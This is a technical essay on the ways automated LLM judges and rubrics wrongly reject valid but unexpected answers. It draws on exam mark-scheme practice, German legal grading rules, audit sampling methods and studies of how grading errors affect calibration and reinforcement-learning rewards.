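What a judge needs also depends on the task. A long proof or legal opinion earns partial credit, so the judge needs to know what each part is worth. For a short question, it mostly needs the result. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of physics work. Official solutions made the judges more accurate on structured questions and improved their ranking of the answers. On 55 scripts of five essays each, marking guidance did not improve the ranking. Showing the judges essays with known marks brought their average mark close to the human average, but their ranking still had almost no relation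 to the human ranking.

The essays in Lin's study received nearly the same marks under every condition. Either they were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart. There is no way to know which without human grades, and even those would help little if the graders disagreed with each other.

A judge also has to be able to use what it is given. On ProofBench, the reference solution alone reduced o3's error from 1.68 to 1.33, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 2.84 to 2.74. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) gave judges expert-refined rubrics for university-level proofs, and several still graded too generously. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. The experts had instructions to give full credit to valid approaches that differed from the reference, so the gap probably isn't due to experts rejecting valid but unexpected proofs.

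Finally, the studies measure different things, and the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues also gave judges false solutions, which made the marks less accurate but left the answers in roughly the right order. The false solutions would have seemed harmless if the study had reported only rank correlation. Lin's measure goes up when judges agree with one another, whether or not they are right. None of these figures counts valid unexpected answers separately.

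### A study that counts rejected valid answers

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, come closest to measuring the error that matters here. They studied 115 patches for 48 bugs in Google's code. Every patch passed the test that had exposed its bug, but human raters judged only 44 of the patches valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the known fix, and engineers had edited it.

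The same model then judged the patches with different groundings. The counts below follow from the rates that Shi and colleagues report.

| Grounding | Valid patches rejected, of 44 | Invalid patches accepted, of 71 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rubric edited by people | 3 | 22 |
| The same rubric, unedited | 15 | 19 |
| The known fix | 7 | 29 |

With the unedited rubric, the judge rejected a third of the valid patches, twice as many as when it saw the known fix itself. The rubric had turned details of that fix into requirements. This is good evidence that a judge can do worse with a rubric drawn from a reference than with the reference itself. *Rubricon* (2026) reports the same tendency in an experiment that compared responses with one expert's answer and turned the flaws it found into criteria. These criteria often required the expert's particular choices.

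The edited rubric has an unfair advantage in this comparison, because the human raters also used it to decide which patches were valid. But that can't explain why the known fix did better than the unedited rubric. That difference is only eight patches, a small number to rely on, and Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the 44 valid patches differed substantially from the known fix. They also didn't test a judge with no grounding, so we can't tell from the study how many valid patches such a judge would have accepted.

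### Matching the grounding to the task

The table below combines these comparisons with the earlier experiments. Most of the evidence is about average accuracy or agreement, so the claims about unusual answers are largely inferred.

| Kind of task | Grounding to try | Rests on evidence | Rests on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual question | Reference answers, plus facts looked up from the question alone | Feng and colleagues found fewer wrongful rejections with one judge model | The benefit is greatest where facts change or keys are incomplete |
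| Exam question with one correct result | Official answer | Lin found more agreement between judges, and Yeadon and colleagues found marks closer to human ones | A judge able to solve the question can also spot a faulty key |
| Mathematical proof | Marking scheme applied flexibly, with the reference solution for a strong judge | Ma and colleagues found lower average error | Flexible marking protects proofs by unusual routes |
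| Bug fix | Tests, then a rubric that people have checked for needless requirements | Shi and colleagues found fewer valid patches rejected, in a small sample | The same holds for larger changes to a program |
| Law exam | Point scheme and sample solution, with separate paths for defensible alternatives | Al Zubaer and colleagues found that both documents brought most of the stronger judges closer to human grades | The separate paths prevent wrongful rejections |
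| Essay or story | Criteria without a single reference, and human grades for comparison | Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary reference made judging story endings less accurate | Criteria alone lead the judge to credit originality |
| New finding | A proof check or a test run | None of these comparisons covers it | The whole entry |

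## Writing a rubric that can credit answers nobody listed

Exam boards, which call a rubric a mark scheme, have long had to prepare markers for answers that the question writer did not foresee. *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment* (Pollitt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2008) examined the questions and mark schemes for 1,913 items from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. One question asked for a hardwood commonly used in children's toys. The mark scheme listed only beech, but material that the British toy trade association had written for GCSE students also recommended elm and cherry.

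### Predicting what people will answer

Pollitt and colleagues compare the answers an examiner expects with the answers students give. In their example, "beech" is a good answer that the examiner expected, while "cherry" is a good answer that a student could easily give but the examiner did not expect. The examiner may also expect answers that no student gives, and poor answers can fall into any of these groups. The aim is to make the expected and actual answers overlap as much as possible, and above all to leave few good answers that the examiner did not expect.

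They predict answers by following a student through reading the question, thinking about it and writing. They recommend imagining a nervous, borderline student, because stress makes people misread. One of their examples is about Peter, who runs a café from a trailer. For six marks, students must "state and explain three ways" he could have increased his sales at Site A.

1. **Reading.** The previous questions were about revenue and profit, so the student is already thinking about money. "Could have" might refer to chances Peter missed or ask for advice. The site comes at the end of the sentence, and a hurried student may not take it in.
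2. **Thinking.** One student recalls marketing strategies from class. Another pictures a real café.
3. **Writing.** The student has to guess what counts as an explanation, and whether roadside signs and an advertisement on local radio are one way or two.

Comparing these predictions with the mark scheme shows where the scheme will cause trouble. Each way earns one mark and its explanation another, though an example such as "by putting signs out on the road" counts as an explanation. All forms of advertising together can earn only two marks, so a student who offers signs and radio as two separate ways will lose marks under a rule the question did not mention.

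Pollitt and colleagues recommend that the author start with an idea for a task, describe the answers that better and worse students should give, draft the mark scheme, and only then write the question. A second person then predicts the answers to the draft question, and the two of them revise the question and the mark scheme. The second person is useful because the author already knows what the question is supposed to mean.

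Changing the question is sometimes easier than changing the mark scheme. In an earlier experiment, researchers put the word "shape" in capitals in a question about a valley's shape, and the success rate rose from 8.3% to 37.5%.

Rubric writers can also collect hundreds of answers from several models before finalizing the rubric. But models trained on similar text may all miss the same unusual approach, so the rubric still needs a rule for unpredicted answers. Pollitt and colleagues did not test whether their procedure reduces the number of unpredicted answers. The main evidence for it is the number of faults it helped them find.

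### Stating the principle behind the credit

AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a literature review for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, describes four levels of mark scheme, following Pollitt and colleagues. The table applies them to the question about hardwood. Apart from "Beech", the wordings are invented.

| Level | What markers get | Example | What happens to "cherry" |
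|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No real guidance | "Any suitable answer" | Depends on the marker |
| 1 | A model answer | "Beech" | Probably rejected |
| 2 | A list of acceptable answers, sometimes with unacceptable ones | "Beech, elm or maple. Not pine" | Probably rejected |
| 3 | The principle behind the credit | "Any wood from a broad-leaved tree that toymakers commonly use, such as beech" | Accepted by a marker who knows about wood |

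A principle also helps when a student uses a method the mark scheme doesn't list. One GCSE question asked for the weekly wage bill of eight mechanics who each work 40 hours at £11 an hour. The mark scheme gives one mark for 440 × 8 and one for 3,520. Suppose a student works out the total hours first, gets 340 instead of 320, and multiplies by £11 to get £3,740. The method is sound, but the marker has no guidance on whether it earns a mark. If the mark scheme included the line "one mark for any valid method, even if the arithmetic is wrong", the marker would know to give one mark.

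Lists can also lead markers to accept poor answers. For a question on how glaciers wear away rock, the mark scheme lists nine points, and any four earn full marks. Pollitt and colleagues show that a student could get full marks for writing that gravity moves the glacier slowly and that the glacier smooths the surface over time. That answer doesn't explain that the glacier wears away rock because stones in the ice scrape the ground.

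A list can also undervalue a better answer. In a question about carbon-fiber bicycle frames, "lighter" and "stronger" each earn two marks if explained. "A good strength-to-weight ratio" covers both ideas but earns only two marks in total.

A principle is harder to write than a list of answers because the author has to work out what the question is meant to measure. The judge also needs more knowledge to apply it. For this reason *Rubricon*, a system in which language models write rubrics, gives its models nearly the opposite advice, which is to replace "any of the actors in 'The Princess Bride'" with a list of names. The example list has 18 names. The judge in that system sees only the answer and one criterion, and it can't look anything up.

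A judge given only the list will reject an actor with a small part whom the author forgot, and one given only the principle can go wrong if it doesn't know the cast. A sensible rubric would state the principle, give the list as examples, and have the judge either look up any answer that isn't on the list or report that it is uncertain.

### What exam research found about agreement

More flexible mark schemes may make markers disagree more. AlphaPlus summarizes work by the Cambridge researcher Tom Bramley, who measured how often examiners and their team leaders gave exactly the same mark in 38 public exams. For questions with a single correct answer, agreement was lower when the mark scheme contained extra rules and variants or listed wrong answers. For questions marked point by point, agreement was often higher when the scheme contained extra rules.

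This is weak evidence for keeping a rubric rigid. Exam authors may add rules to the questions that are hardest to mark, in which case the extra rules didn't cause the disagreement. The team leaders could also see the examiner's mark, which may have influenced theirs. Most importantly, markers whose rubric lists only "beech" will agree almost perfectly, but they will all reject "cherry".

Black, Suto and Bramley later compared examiners' marks with marks senior examiners had agreed on beforehand. Examiners were less accurate on atypical answers than typical ones. AlphaPlus takes this as support for stating the principle for awarding credit, but the study did not test whether doing so helps.

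Accuracy was also lower where the senior examiners had argued more or taken longer over the right mark. Some of those answers may have had more than one legitimate mark, so an examiner who disagreed with the official one wasn't necessarily wrong. Nagl recommends that people who validate AI judges accept a set of grades when several are defensible. In a study he cites, judges performed up to 31% worse when they were chosen for how well they matched labels from raters who had to pick a single option.

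Another study in the Ofqual review, by Suto and Nádas, looked at GCSE mathematics and physics. In mathematics, marking was less accurate when markers had to carry a student's earlier error forward, and alternative answers also affected accuracy. Suto and Nádas warned against simply removing such questions, because the exam might then no longer test important skills. Similarly, dropping every question with several good answers from an AI benchmark would make the grades more consistent, but it would defeat much of the purpose of asking open-ended questions.

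More guidance doesn't necessarily help either. In English tests for pupils aged about 14, markers had the assessment objectives, illustrative content, performance descriptions and sample answers. They relied mainly on the performance descriptions and remained unsure about several key issues. AlphaPlus concludes that the amount of detail had obscured the principle. Nobody has shown that AI judges have exactly this problem, but it is easy to put the principle first and keep it short.

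### Answer latitude in German law

German lawyers use the term answer latitude (*Antwortspielraum*) for the rule, mentioned earlier, that examiners must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution wrong. Nagl traces the rule to 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court. It applies to exams that control entry to a profession, because the constitution protects the freedom to choose one.

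Courts fully review whether an examiner has marked a defensible answer wrong. They give examiners much more freedom to judge how persuasive or well structured an answer is.

Examiners must also not count the same error twice. If a candidate makes a wrong decision early on, some later reasoning may be wrong only because it depends on that decision. German lawyers call this a follow-on error (*Folgefehler*). The examiner must not penalize it as a new mistake, but can decide how much weight it still has.

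English exam boards have a similar rule called "error carried forward". Earlier in the paper about Peter's café, students calculate his revenue (£100,000) and then subtract costs of £60,000 to find his profit. A student who wrongly calculates the revenue as £110,000 and then gives a profit of £50,000 still earns full marks for the second calculation.

### Rewarding the argument

Nagl bases his rubric design on these legal duties. His first choice is to give credit for arguments and for meeting requirements, but not for bare results. Under the criterion "concludes that the contract is valid", one of the two law students who disagree about a contract would automatically fail, and anyone who guessed the expected conclusion would get credit. Both students could meet a criterion about the quality of the argument.

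This works when the disagreement changes only the conclusion or the reasons for it. If a different conclusion also adds or removes later steps, the rubric needs a separate path for it. Nagl argues that the points on each path should reflect equal performance rather than equal length.

He also lets the grader award a small reserve of points, for instance up to a tenth of the total, for an unforeseen but sound solution, provided the grader gives a written reason. This partly answers Sadler's objection about emergent criteria, the qualities that make work good but aren't on the list. But one point out of ten can't make up for six lost because the answer used an unexpected approach.

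### When an answer makes a step unnecessary

In Nagl's main example, question A is worth 4 points and step B is worth 6. The answer to A determines whether B comes up. Suppose A asks whether a contract is valid, and B asks what the seller owes under it.

One student argues well that the contract is valid, then works out what the seller owes, and earns 4 + 6 = 10 points. Another argues equally well that it is invalid and earns 4 points for A. An invalid contract gives the seller nothing to perform, so this student rightly leaves out B. The second student's total could be worked out in two obvious ways, and both are unfair:

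- **Out of 10.** The student gets 4 out of 10, or 40%. The other 60% is lost for omitting a step that the student's own defensible answer had made unnecessary.
- **Rescaled to 4.** The student gets 4 out of 4, or 100%, the same as someone who did both parts well. The shorter piece of work has become a perfect score.

Rescaling can also hurt the second student. Losing one point on A would reduce their score to 75%, while the same mistake would leave the first student with 90%.

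Marking B "not applicable" therefore doesn't settle the total. Nagl says the examiner needs a rule that gives both paths a comparable chance to earn points. For example, the examiner could make the shorter path worth 10 points too, with 4 for the decision on A and 6 for work that this path demands, such as answering the best argument for validity and explaining whether the buyer gets the money back. The examiner could also change the task. German exams can ask for an auxiliary opinion (*Hilfsgutachten*), in which candidates continue as if they had decided the other way. B is then still expected, and both students can earn all 10 points.

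A third student might plainly misread the statute, conclude that the contract is invalid, and leave out B. This student loses points on A for the error. Deducting all 6 points for B could punish the same mistake twice, but awarding them would give credit for work the student never did. The examiner has to decide how much the missing step matters. If the student wrote something that depends on the wrong conclusion, the examiner should judge it as if that conclusion were correct and count any new mistake separately.

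A rubric that records only the points can't distinguish these cases, because the second and third students both have a blank for B. It also has to record why the step is missing. Nagl would keep four states apart from "met":

| State | Meaning | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Not met | The step was needed, and the answer doesn't do it properly | No points, subject to the rule on follow-on errors |
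| Not applicable | A defensible earlier decision made the step unnecessary | The examiner's rule for the total |
| Uncertain | The judge can't tell whether the answer meets the criterion | A person decides |
| Check failed | The judge quoted a passage that isn't in the answer | Another run or a person, but never a deduction |

"Check failed" is needed because Nagl wants the judge to quote the passage that earns each credit, and a program to confirm that the passage is in the answer. If it isn't, the mistake is the grading system's. The program can't check whether the judge interpreted the quotation correctly. For example, a student may state a rule only to reject it.

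Without these states, a judge can fail an answer on a criterion that doesn't apply to it. This happened in *Rubricon*, whose judge can answer only yes or no. One criterion about the anesthetic lidocaine began "If the response mentions essential medicine status" and required that the status be correct. An answer by GPT-5.2 didn't mention this status, but the judge scored it as a failure.

### Wording the instructions for a judge

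Several published prompts deal with answers that differ from the reference, though they give the judge very different amounts of freedom.

| Source of the prompt | Who reads it | Status of the reference | Treatment of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* | Judge | The only standard | The judge must not argue for another answer |
| BenGER | Judge | The standard for grading | Comparable points if the alternative is defensible and soundly argued |
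| ProofBench, flexible version | Judge | The expected route | The judge can match a valid alternative to equivalent points |
| *Rubricon* | Model that writes the rubric | One example of a good answer | Other good answers should still pass |

The BenGER and ProofBench prompts treat the reference as sufficient but not as the only right answer, which still leaves the judge with a lot to decide. "Comparable points" doesn't specify what to do with the 6 points for a step that the alternative doesn't need. Matching an alternative to equivalent points works only if the two routes have corresponding parts. For example, a growing square of dots can prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², but it is hard to say which part of that proof corresponds to "assumes the result for *n*".

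Earlier in the process, *Rubricon* instructs the model that writes the rubric to treat an expert's answer as "not necessarily the only possible type of good response". This should help keep the hidden reference described above out of the criteria.

Nagl's rules could be turned into the following instructions for a judge:

1. The reference solution is one acceptable answer. A different answer can earn full credit.
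2. Before scoring anything, record what the answer decides at each point where the solution can branch, and quote the passage.
3. Give credit for stating the requirement, applying it to the facts and giving reasons. Do not add or remove points because of the conclusion alone.
4. If a defensible earlier decision makes a step unnecessary, mark the step "not applicable" and name the decision.
5. Judge later steps against the answer's own earlier decision. List new errors separately.
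6. If the answer takes a path that is not in the rubric, do not force it into the closest one. Describe the path and refer the answer to a person.
7. If the answer contradicts itself about which path it takes, report both decisions. Do not choose the one that scores higher.
8. If you cannot tell whether a criterion is met, mark it "uncertain". Do not calculate the total.

The third instruction is for questions with more than one defensible conclusion. For the wage bill, the correct result should earn a mark too. The last instruction has ordinary code add up the points, because models sometimes get the total wrong.

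The second instruction is especially important if the judge grades one criterion at a time. The judge might read an ambiguous answer differently in separate calls, treating the contract as valid in one and invalid in another. Recording the decision once and passing it to every later call would prevent this.

These instructions have not been tested. The earlier comparisons of flexible and strict prompts suggest that developers should try them on the model that will do the grading. The fourth instruction works only if the judge can tell a defensible decision from a wrong one, which is often the hardest part of grading.

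### How Rubricon checks criteria for other valid routes

As noted earlier, *Rubricon* warns that criteria drawn from comparisons with one expert's answer tend to overfit to that answer, but it gives no figures for how often this happened.

In the final system, a model instead reviews an answer after seeing only the task, without the expert's answer or the rubric. Another model then turns the flaws it reports into criteria, and has to put each one through two tests:

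- Could an answer meet this criterion and still be wrong about the main question?
- Could an answer get the main question right by another valid route and fail this criterion?

If either answer is yes, the model should drop the criterion or give it less weight. When there are several valid routes, it can also rewrite the criterion to credit any of them. "Assumes the result for *n*" fails the second test because the proof with dots is valid without that assumption. Human authors could use this test too, since one good counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is too narrow.

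The system later drops criteria that look misleading, which it defines as those where a weaker model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than a stronger model's. This won't reliably catch criteria that require one particular method. For example, if the stronger model nearly always uses induction and the weaker one often fails to prove anything, "assumes the result for *n*" will look like an excellent criterion.

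On four benchmarks, the rankings from these rubrics had an average correlation of 0.428 with those from expert-written rubrics, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative method. The generated rubrics therefore match the experts' more closely, but the expert rubrics may also require one particular approach, so the result doesn't show that fewer valid alternatives fail under them. The developers recommend having experts review all the generated rubrics.

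### When a person should decide

Nagl would have the judge refer an answer to the examiner in any of these situations:

- The answer takes a path that nobody foresaw.
- It contradicts itself.
- The judge can't apply one of the criteria.
- A quotation fails its check.
- The judge has given no credit where credit was possible.
- The grade is close to the pass mark.

These referrals don't depend on the judge's confidence, because a confident judge can be wrong. It may be especially confident when an answer looks nothing like the reference. For exams that count, German law goes further and requires the examiner to read every script, so the judge's grade can only be a proposal. Nagl suggests that examiners form their own view before seeing the proposal, because people tend to move towards a grade they have already seen. Nobody has tested how often examiners would catch a mistake the judge was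 confident about.

Referrals can take a lot of time. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items for the results to be as accurate as human grading. Someone running a large benchmark could reduce the work by grouping answers that take the same approach and asking an expert to rule on the approach once. The expert would still need to check some individual answers, because a valid approach can be carried out badly.

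### Changing the rubric and regrading

Whoever is responsible for the standard should be the one to change it, and in an exam that is the examiner. A model may draft the rubric or propose a new path, but the examiner has to review and adopt it. Nagl would have the draft show where each criterion comes from, so that the examiner can tell which criteria the task requires and which the model took from the reference solution or assumed. He would also require the examiner's approval when developers adjust the weights of criteria to fit human scores, because that changes what the grade rewards.

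After a referral, the examiner may find one of three things. The judge may have misapplied a sound criterion, in which case its score needs correcting. The answer may deserve an exception for reasons particular to it, which the examiner should write down. Or the rubric itself may be wrong. The examiner should record which of these happened, because only a change to the rubric automatically affects other answers. If other people could also take the approach that earned an exception, the rubric probably needs changing too.

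Suppose the judge has graded 300 answers to the question about hardwood when it refers the answer "cherry" to the examiner, who agrees that it is correct and changes the rubric. If 12 earlier students also wrote "cherry" and got no credit, they now have a lower score than the next student who writes it. German law requires examiners to apply the same standards to every script, so Nagl would save the corrected rubric as a new version, document the change and regrade every earlier script on the changed criteria.

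Regrading only the students who complain would miss the many who never find out that their answer was valid. Regrading can also lower scores, because a correction to the rubric may remove credit that the old version gave to a wrong answer, or move points from one step to another.

Benchmark developers who have kept the answers can regrade them fairly easily, by rerunning the judge on only the changed criteria and recalculating every model's score. In training, the model has already learned from the earlier rewards by the time someone corrects the rubric, and regrading the old answers won't undo that. Looking for missing paths in advance is therefore much more important for training than for a benchmark.

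## Measuring wrongful rejections and what they cost

Correcting a rubric and regrading helps only if someone notices that the judge rejected a good answer. People seldom reread answers that got no credit, so anyone who relies on a judge has to look for its wrongful rejections.

### Auditing a judge

Labeling every answer by hand would defeat the purpose of having a judge, and a small random sample may contain very few errors. It is more efficient for experts to read all the answers on which judges disagree and only a sample of the rest:

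1. Grade all the answers with several judges that have different groundings, such as one with the answer key and one with retrieved facts. Lock the scores before anyone starts labeling.
2. Collect every answer on which the judges disagree.
3. Draw a random sample of the other answers.
4. Have at least two experts label each of these answers independently. They see the question and the answer, but not the key, the rubric or any score.
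5. Weight each label by 1 divided by the answer's chance of selection.

Feng and colleagues used this design to test FactForm, their grader that adds retrieved facts to the references. They graded 998 answers with FactForm and with three judges that had only the references. An answer counted as disputed if FactForm's score differed from another judge's by at least 0.25, if the two fell on opposite sides of 0.5, or if one of the two graders gave no score. The annotators labeled all 167 disputed answers and 233 of the other 831.

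Every disputed answer was sampled, so each counts once. Each of the others had a 233/831 chance of being sampled, so it counts 831/233 times, or about 3.57. With these weights, the 400 labels represent all 998 answers. Without them, FactForm's estimated balanced error would almost double, from 0.077 to 0.146, because the disputed answers are harder and make up 42% of the sample but only 17% of all answers.

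The weights belong in both the numerator and the denominator of a wrongful rejection rate. Suppose 100 of the disputed answers and 150 of the answers sampled from the rest deserve credit, and a judge rejected 40 of those 100 and 2 of those 150. Its wrongful rejection rate is (40 + 2 × 3.57) / (100 + 150 × 3.57), or 7.4%. Without the weights, it would seem to be 42 out of 250, or 16.8%.

The two annotators spent about 11 and 7 hours on the 400 answers, which is manageable, though specialist answers would take much longer than trivia. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 on the random sample but only 0.50 on the disputed answers, so the labels were least certain on the answers that mattered most. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, first siding with one annotator on all 44 disagreements and then with the other. FactForm's balanced error was 0.101 and 0.085, against 0.126 and 0.128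 for the yes-or-no judge. FactForm had the lower error both times, but its lead was 0.025 or 0.043 depending on the annotator.

This design can miss errors that all the judges share. If every judge rejects the same valid approach, the answers that use it never count as disputed, and only the random sample can reveal them. If an approach appears in three of the 831 undisputed answers, there is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of the three. An auditor mainly worried about wrongful rejection could sample more heavily from the answers that every judge rejected and adjust the weights to match.

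### When the human graders used the same key

Agreement with human graders can hide wrongful rejections if the graders used the same key as the judge. A judge that copied the original key-based labels in the FactForm audit would be in perfect agreement with them (a kappa of 1), yet by the audit's estimates it would reject more than a fifth of the factually correct answers. A developer who adjusted a judge to agree better with those labels could easily make it worse.

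*Theoria* (2026) reports two counts of correct answers for a system that certifies answers to questions from HLE-Verified, the corrected benchmark described earlier. Of 105 certified answers, 96 matched the key. The other nine differed from it in matters such as convention or interpretation, and the second count accepts all nine as defensible. That count may be too generous, because someone who looks for a defense of an answer will often find one. Reporting both counts at least shows how much the result depends on the key.

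After experts have recorded their own labels, they can look at the key and explain each difference. The auditor then learns whether the key was too narrow or the expert made a mistake.

### Planting answers with a known verdict

An audit covers only the kinds of answer that models happened to give. To test others, the auditor can slip in answers whose correct verdict is already known. For the claim that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², with a proof by induction as the reference, the set might look like this:

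| Planted answer | Correct verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An empty answer | Reject | The grading program gives credit by default |
| The reference proof itself | Accept | The program garbles the answer, or the instructions conflict |
| The reference proof in other words | Accept | The judge compares wording |
| The proof with a growing square of dots | Accept | The judge treats induction as required |
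| A proof with dots that miscounts the added border | Reject | The judge credits unfamiliar proofs without checking them |

The last two belong together. A judge that accepts both proofs with dots is probably not checking either of them.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, the audit of math-checking programs mentioned earlier, Xin (2026) planted answers on a large scale by applying 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers. Most of the changes kept the answer's meaning. An answer changed in this way is still correct, so any rejection of it is an error, and nobody has to label anything. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a period to the end of a correct answer could be enough to get it rejected.

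Xin also counted missing verdicts separately from rejections. One checker gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but accepted all the others, while another always gave a verdict and rejected 4.8%. If a grading program records a crash as a zero, both checkers look strict, although the first needs a better parser and the second needs better matching. Tests with planted wrong answers showed that the first checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance grew with the number.

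A low average rate of wrongful rejection can hide a kind of valid answer that the judge tends to reject. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a checker that rejected 6 of 400 valid outputs (1.5%), and all six were surfaces equivalent to the reference but built from a different mesh. Tests that use planted answers should therefore report results separately for each kind of answer.

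Automatic rewrites test only whether a judge accepts different wording. Answers that take a different approach have to come from people, such as experts who have not seen the reference, or from past answers that were credited on appeal. The test needs a fair number of these, because a judge that accepts 30 out of 30 could still have a true rejection rate of almost 10% for that kind of answer. Planted answers also can't show how common each kind is among real answers, so the audit is still necessary.

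### A decision that wrongful rejections can reverse

Developers often base further decisions on a judge's verdicts. Feng and colleagues studied one such decision, the choice of a confidence rule. A language model can state how likely its answer is to be correct, but this figure is often unrealistic. Developers therefore use graded answers to fit a formula that converts it into a more realistic one. They then compare the candidate rules, including using the raw confidence unchanged, and keep the one with the lowest Brier score.

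The Brier score for one answer is the square of the difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is incorrect. The score for a rule is the average over all answers.

In a pilot study, two models answered questions from three public collections. Feng and colleagues fitted and chose the rules using exact match as the grader, then tested them on 141 other answers that people had labeled. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The chosen rules were 0.239 better than raw confidence when graded by exact match, but 0.103 worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when graded by the human labels.

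If a system gave users only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, switching from raw confidence to the chosen rules would have held back 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones.

A formula shows how much each grading error contributes. For two rules *a* and *b*, a grader changes the difference between their Brier scores (*a* minus *b*) by

−2 × Σ *w* (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)(*s* − *Y*),

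where *w* is an answer's weight, *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the two confidences, *s* is the grader's score and *Y* is the true outcome. A negative result favors rule *a*.

One correct answer in the pilot had a raw confidence of 1.00 and a confidence of 0.72 under a converted rule, but exact match marked it wrong. The answer's term is −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56, multiplied by its weight.

The squared errors give the same result. If the outcome is correctly recorded as 1, the converted rule scores 0.0784 and raw confidence scores 0, so raw confidence is ahead by 0.0784. If it is wrongly recorded as 0, the scores are 0.5184 and 1, so the converted rule is ahead by 0.4816. The single error moves the comparison by 0.56 in favor of the rule that assigned less confidence to a correct answer.

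An error has no effect when both rules give the answer the same confidence, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Neither happened with the 48 rejections, which moved the average by 0.342 in total. This implies that the chosen rules were on average about 50 percentage points less confident in those answers than the models themselves were. Exact match had also supplied the verdicts used to fit the formulas, so its rejections first lowered the confidence and then made the low confidence look right.

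The effect was smaller when Feng and colleagues repeated the study with 255 new questions. By the human labels on 144 answers, the chosen rule was 0.017 worse than raw confidence, but the interval (−0.031 to 0.060) includes zero. On the 998 answers from the audit, FactForm and most of the other graders picked the same rule, which was only 0.002 worse than the best. A reversal is therefore a real risk with a very strict grader, but there is little evidence that it happens often.

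### When the grade is the reward

GRPO, a common training method, compares the rewards for a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct, one by the expected route and one by an unexpected route. If the judge accepts both, each has an advantage of 1.73. If it rejects the unexpected one, the expected answer gets 2.65 and the unexpected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers, so the model becomes less likely to take the unexpected route.

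If the unexpected answer is the only correct one and the judge rejects it, all eight answers get a reward of 0. Their advantages are then also 0, so the model learns nothing from the prompt.

*TinyV* measured how often a rule-based mathematics checker rejects correct answers. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for about 50% of the prompts. Two language models regraded the same answers and found no correct answer for only 35%. *TinyV* proposes using a small model to recheck the answers the checker rejects, which adds about 6% overhead to training. The table shows the final accuracy of two models trained with and without this recheck.

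| Model and grading in training | Benchmark of hard-to-check answers | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, checker only | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rejections rechecked | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker only | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rejections rechecked | 69.1% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain was on questions whose answers are hard to check. The other three benchmarks may understate the benefit, because the researchers graded them with the same rule-based checker, which could have rejected some of the improved answers. But they trained only on questions where the checker was known to make such errors, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of questions.

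### Delayed learning and stalled learning

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced grading errors on purpose. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task in which a program can always compute the right answer. The table shows each model's accuracy after 500 training steps.

| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
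| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain math notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that don't use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that wrongful rejections mostly delay learning. That describes Qwen well, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when it lost half its rewards for correct answers. OLMo might have caught up with more training, but a developer with a fixed budget would still end up with a weaker model.

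Rejecting answers because of their form steers models towards the accepted form. Both models learned to avoid the notation that lost them rewards. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. This did little harm to accuracy because a sum is equally correct in any notation or language. If a judge rejects an unfamiliar line of argument, the model may learn to avoid it, which could be a greater loss, but these experiments did not test that.

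Egashira and colleagues point out that a checker that rejects every answer in some subject gives the model nothing to learn from there, since it can't earn a reward. An outdated answer key is worse because it also rewards the wrong answer. Training with the 2020 key would teach a model to name China as the most populous country.

Real judges can come close to this on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that was given no references and rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of those to the easiest. They also report that rule-based checkers recognized 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. An average across subjects and difficulty levels would hide these gaps.

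### Why tolerance of random errors is limited comfort

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report that training can withstand many errors in test results. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. With a set probability, they swapped passes and failures in all the test results for a whole group of answers. On 90 other problems, the model's score stayed within 1 point of error-free training at error rates of up to 20% and was about 2 points lower at 30%. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses. The best score was 8 points lower at 40% and 30 points lower at 50%.

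Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one. At 20%, the average advantage still has the correct sign and 60% of its original size, which explains this tolerance.

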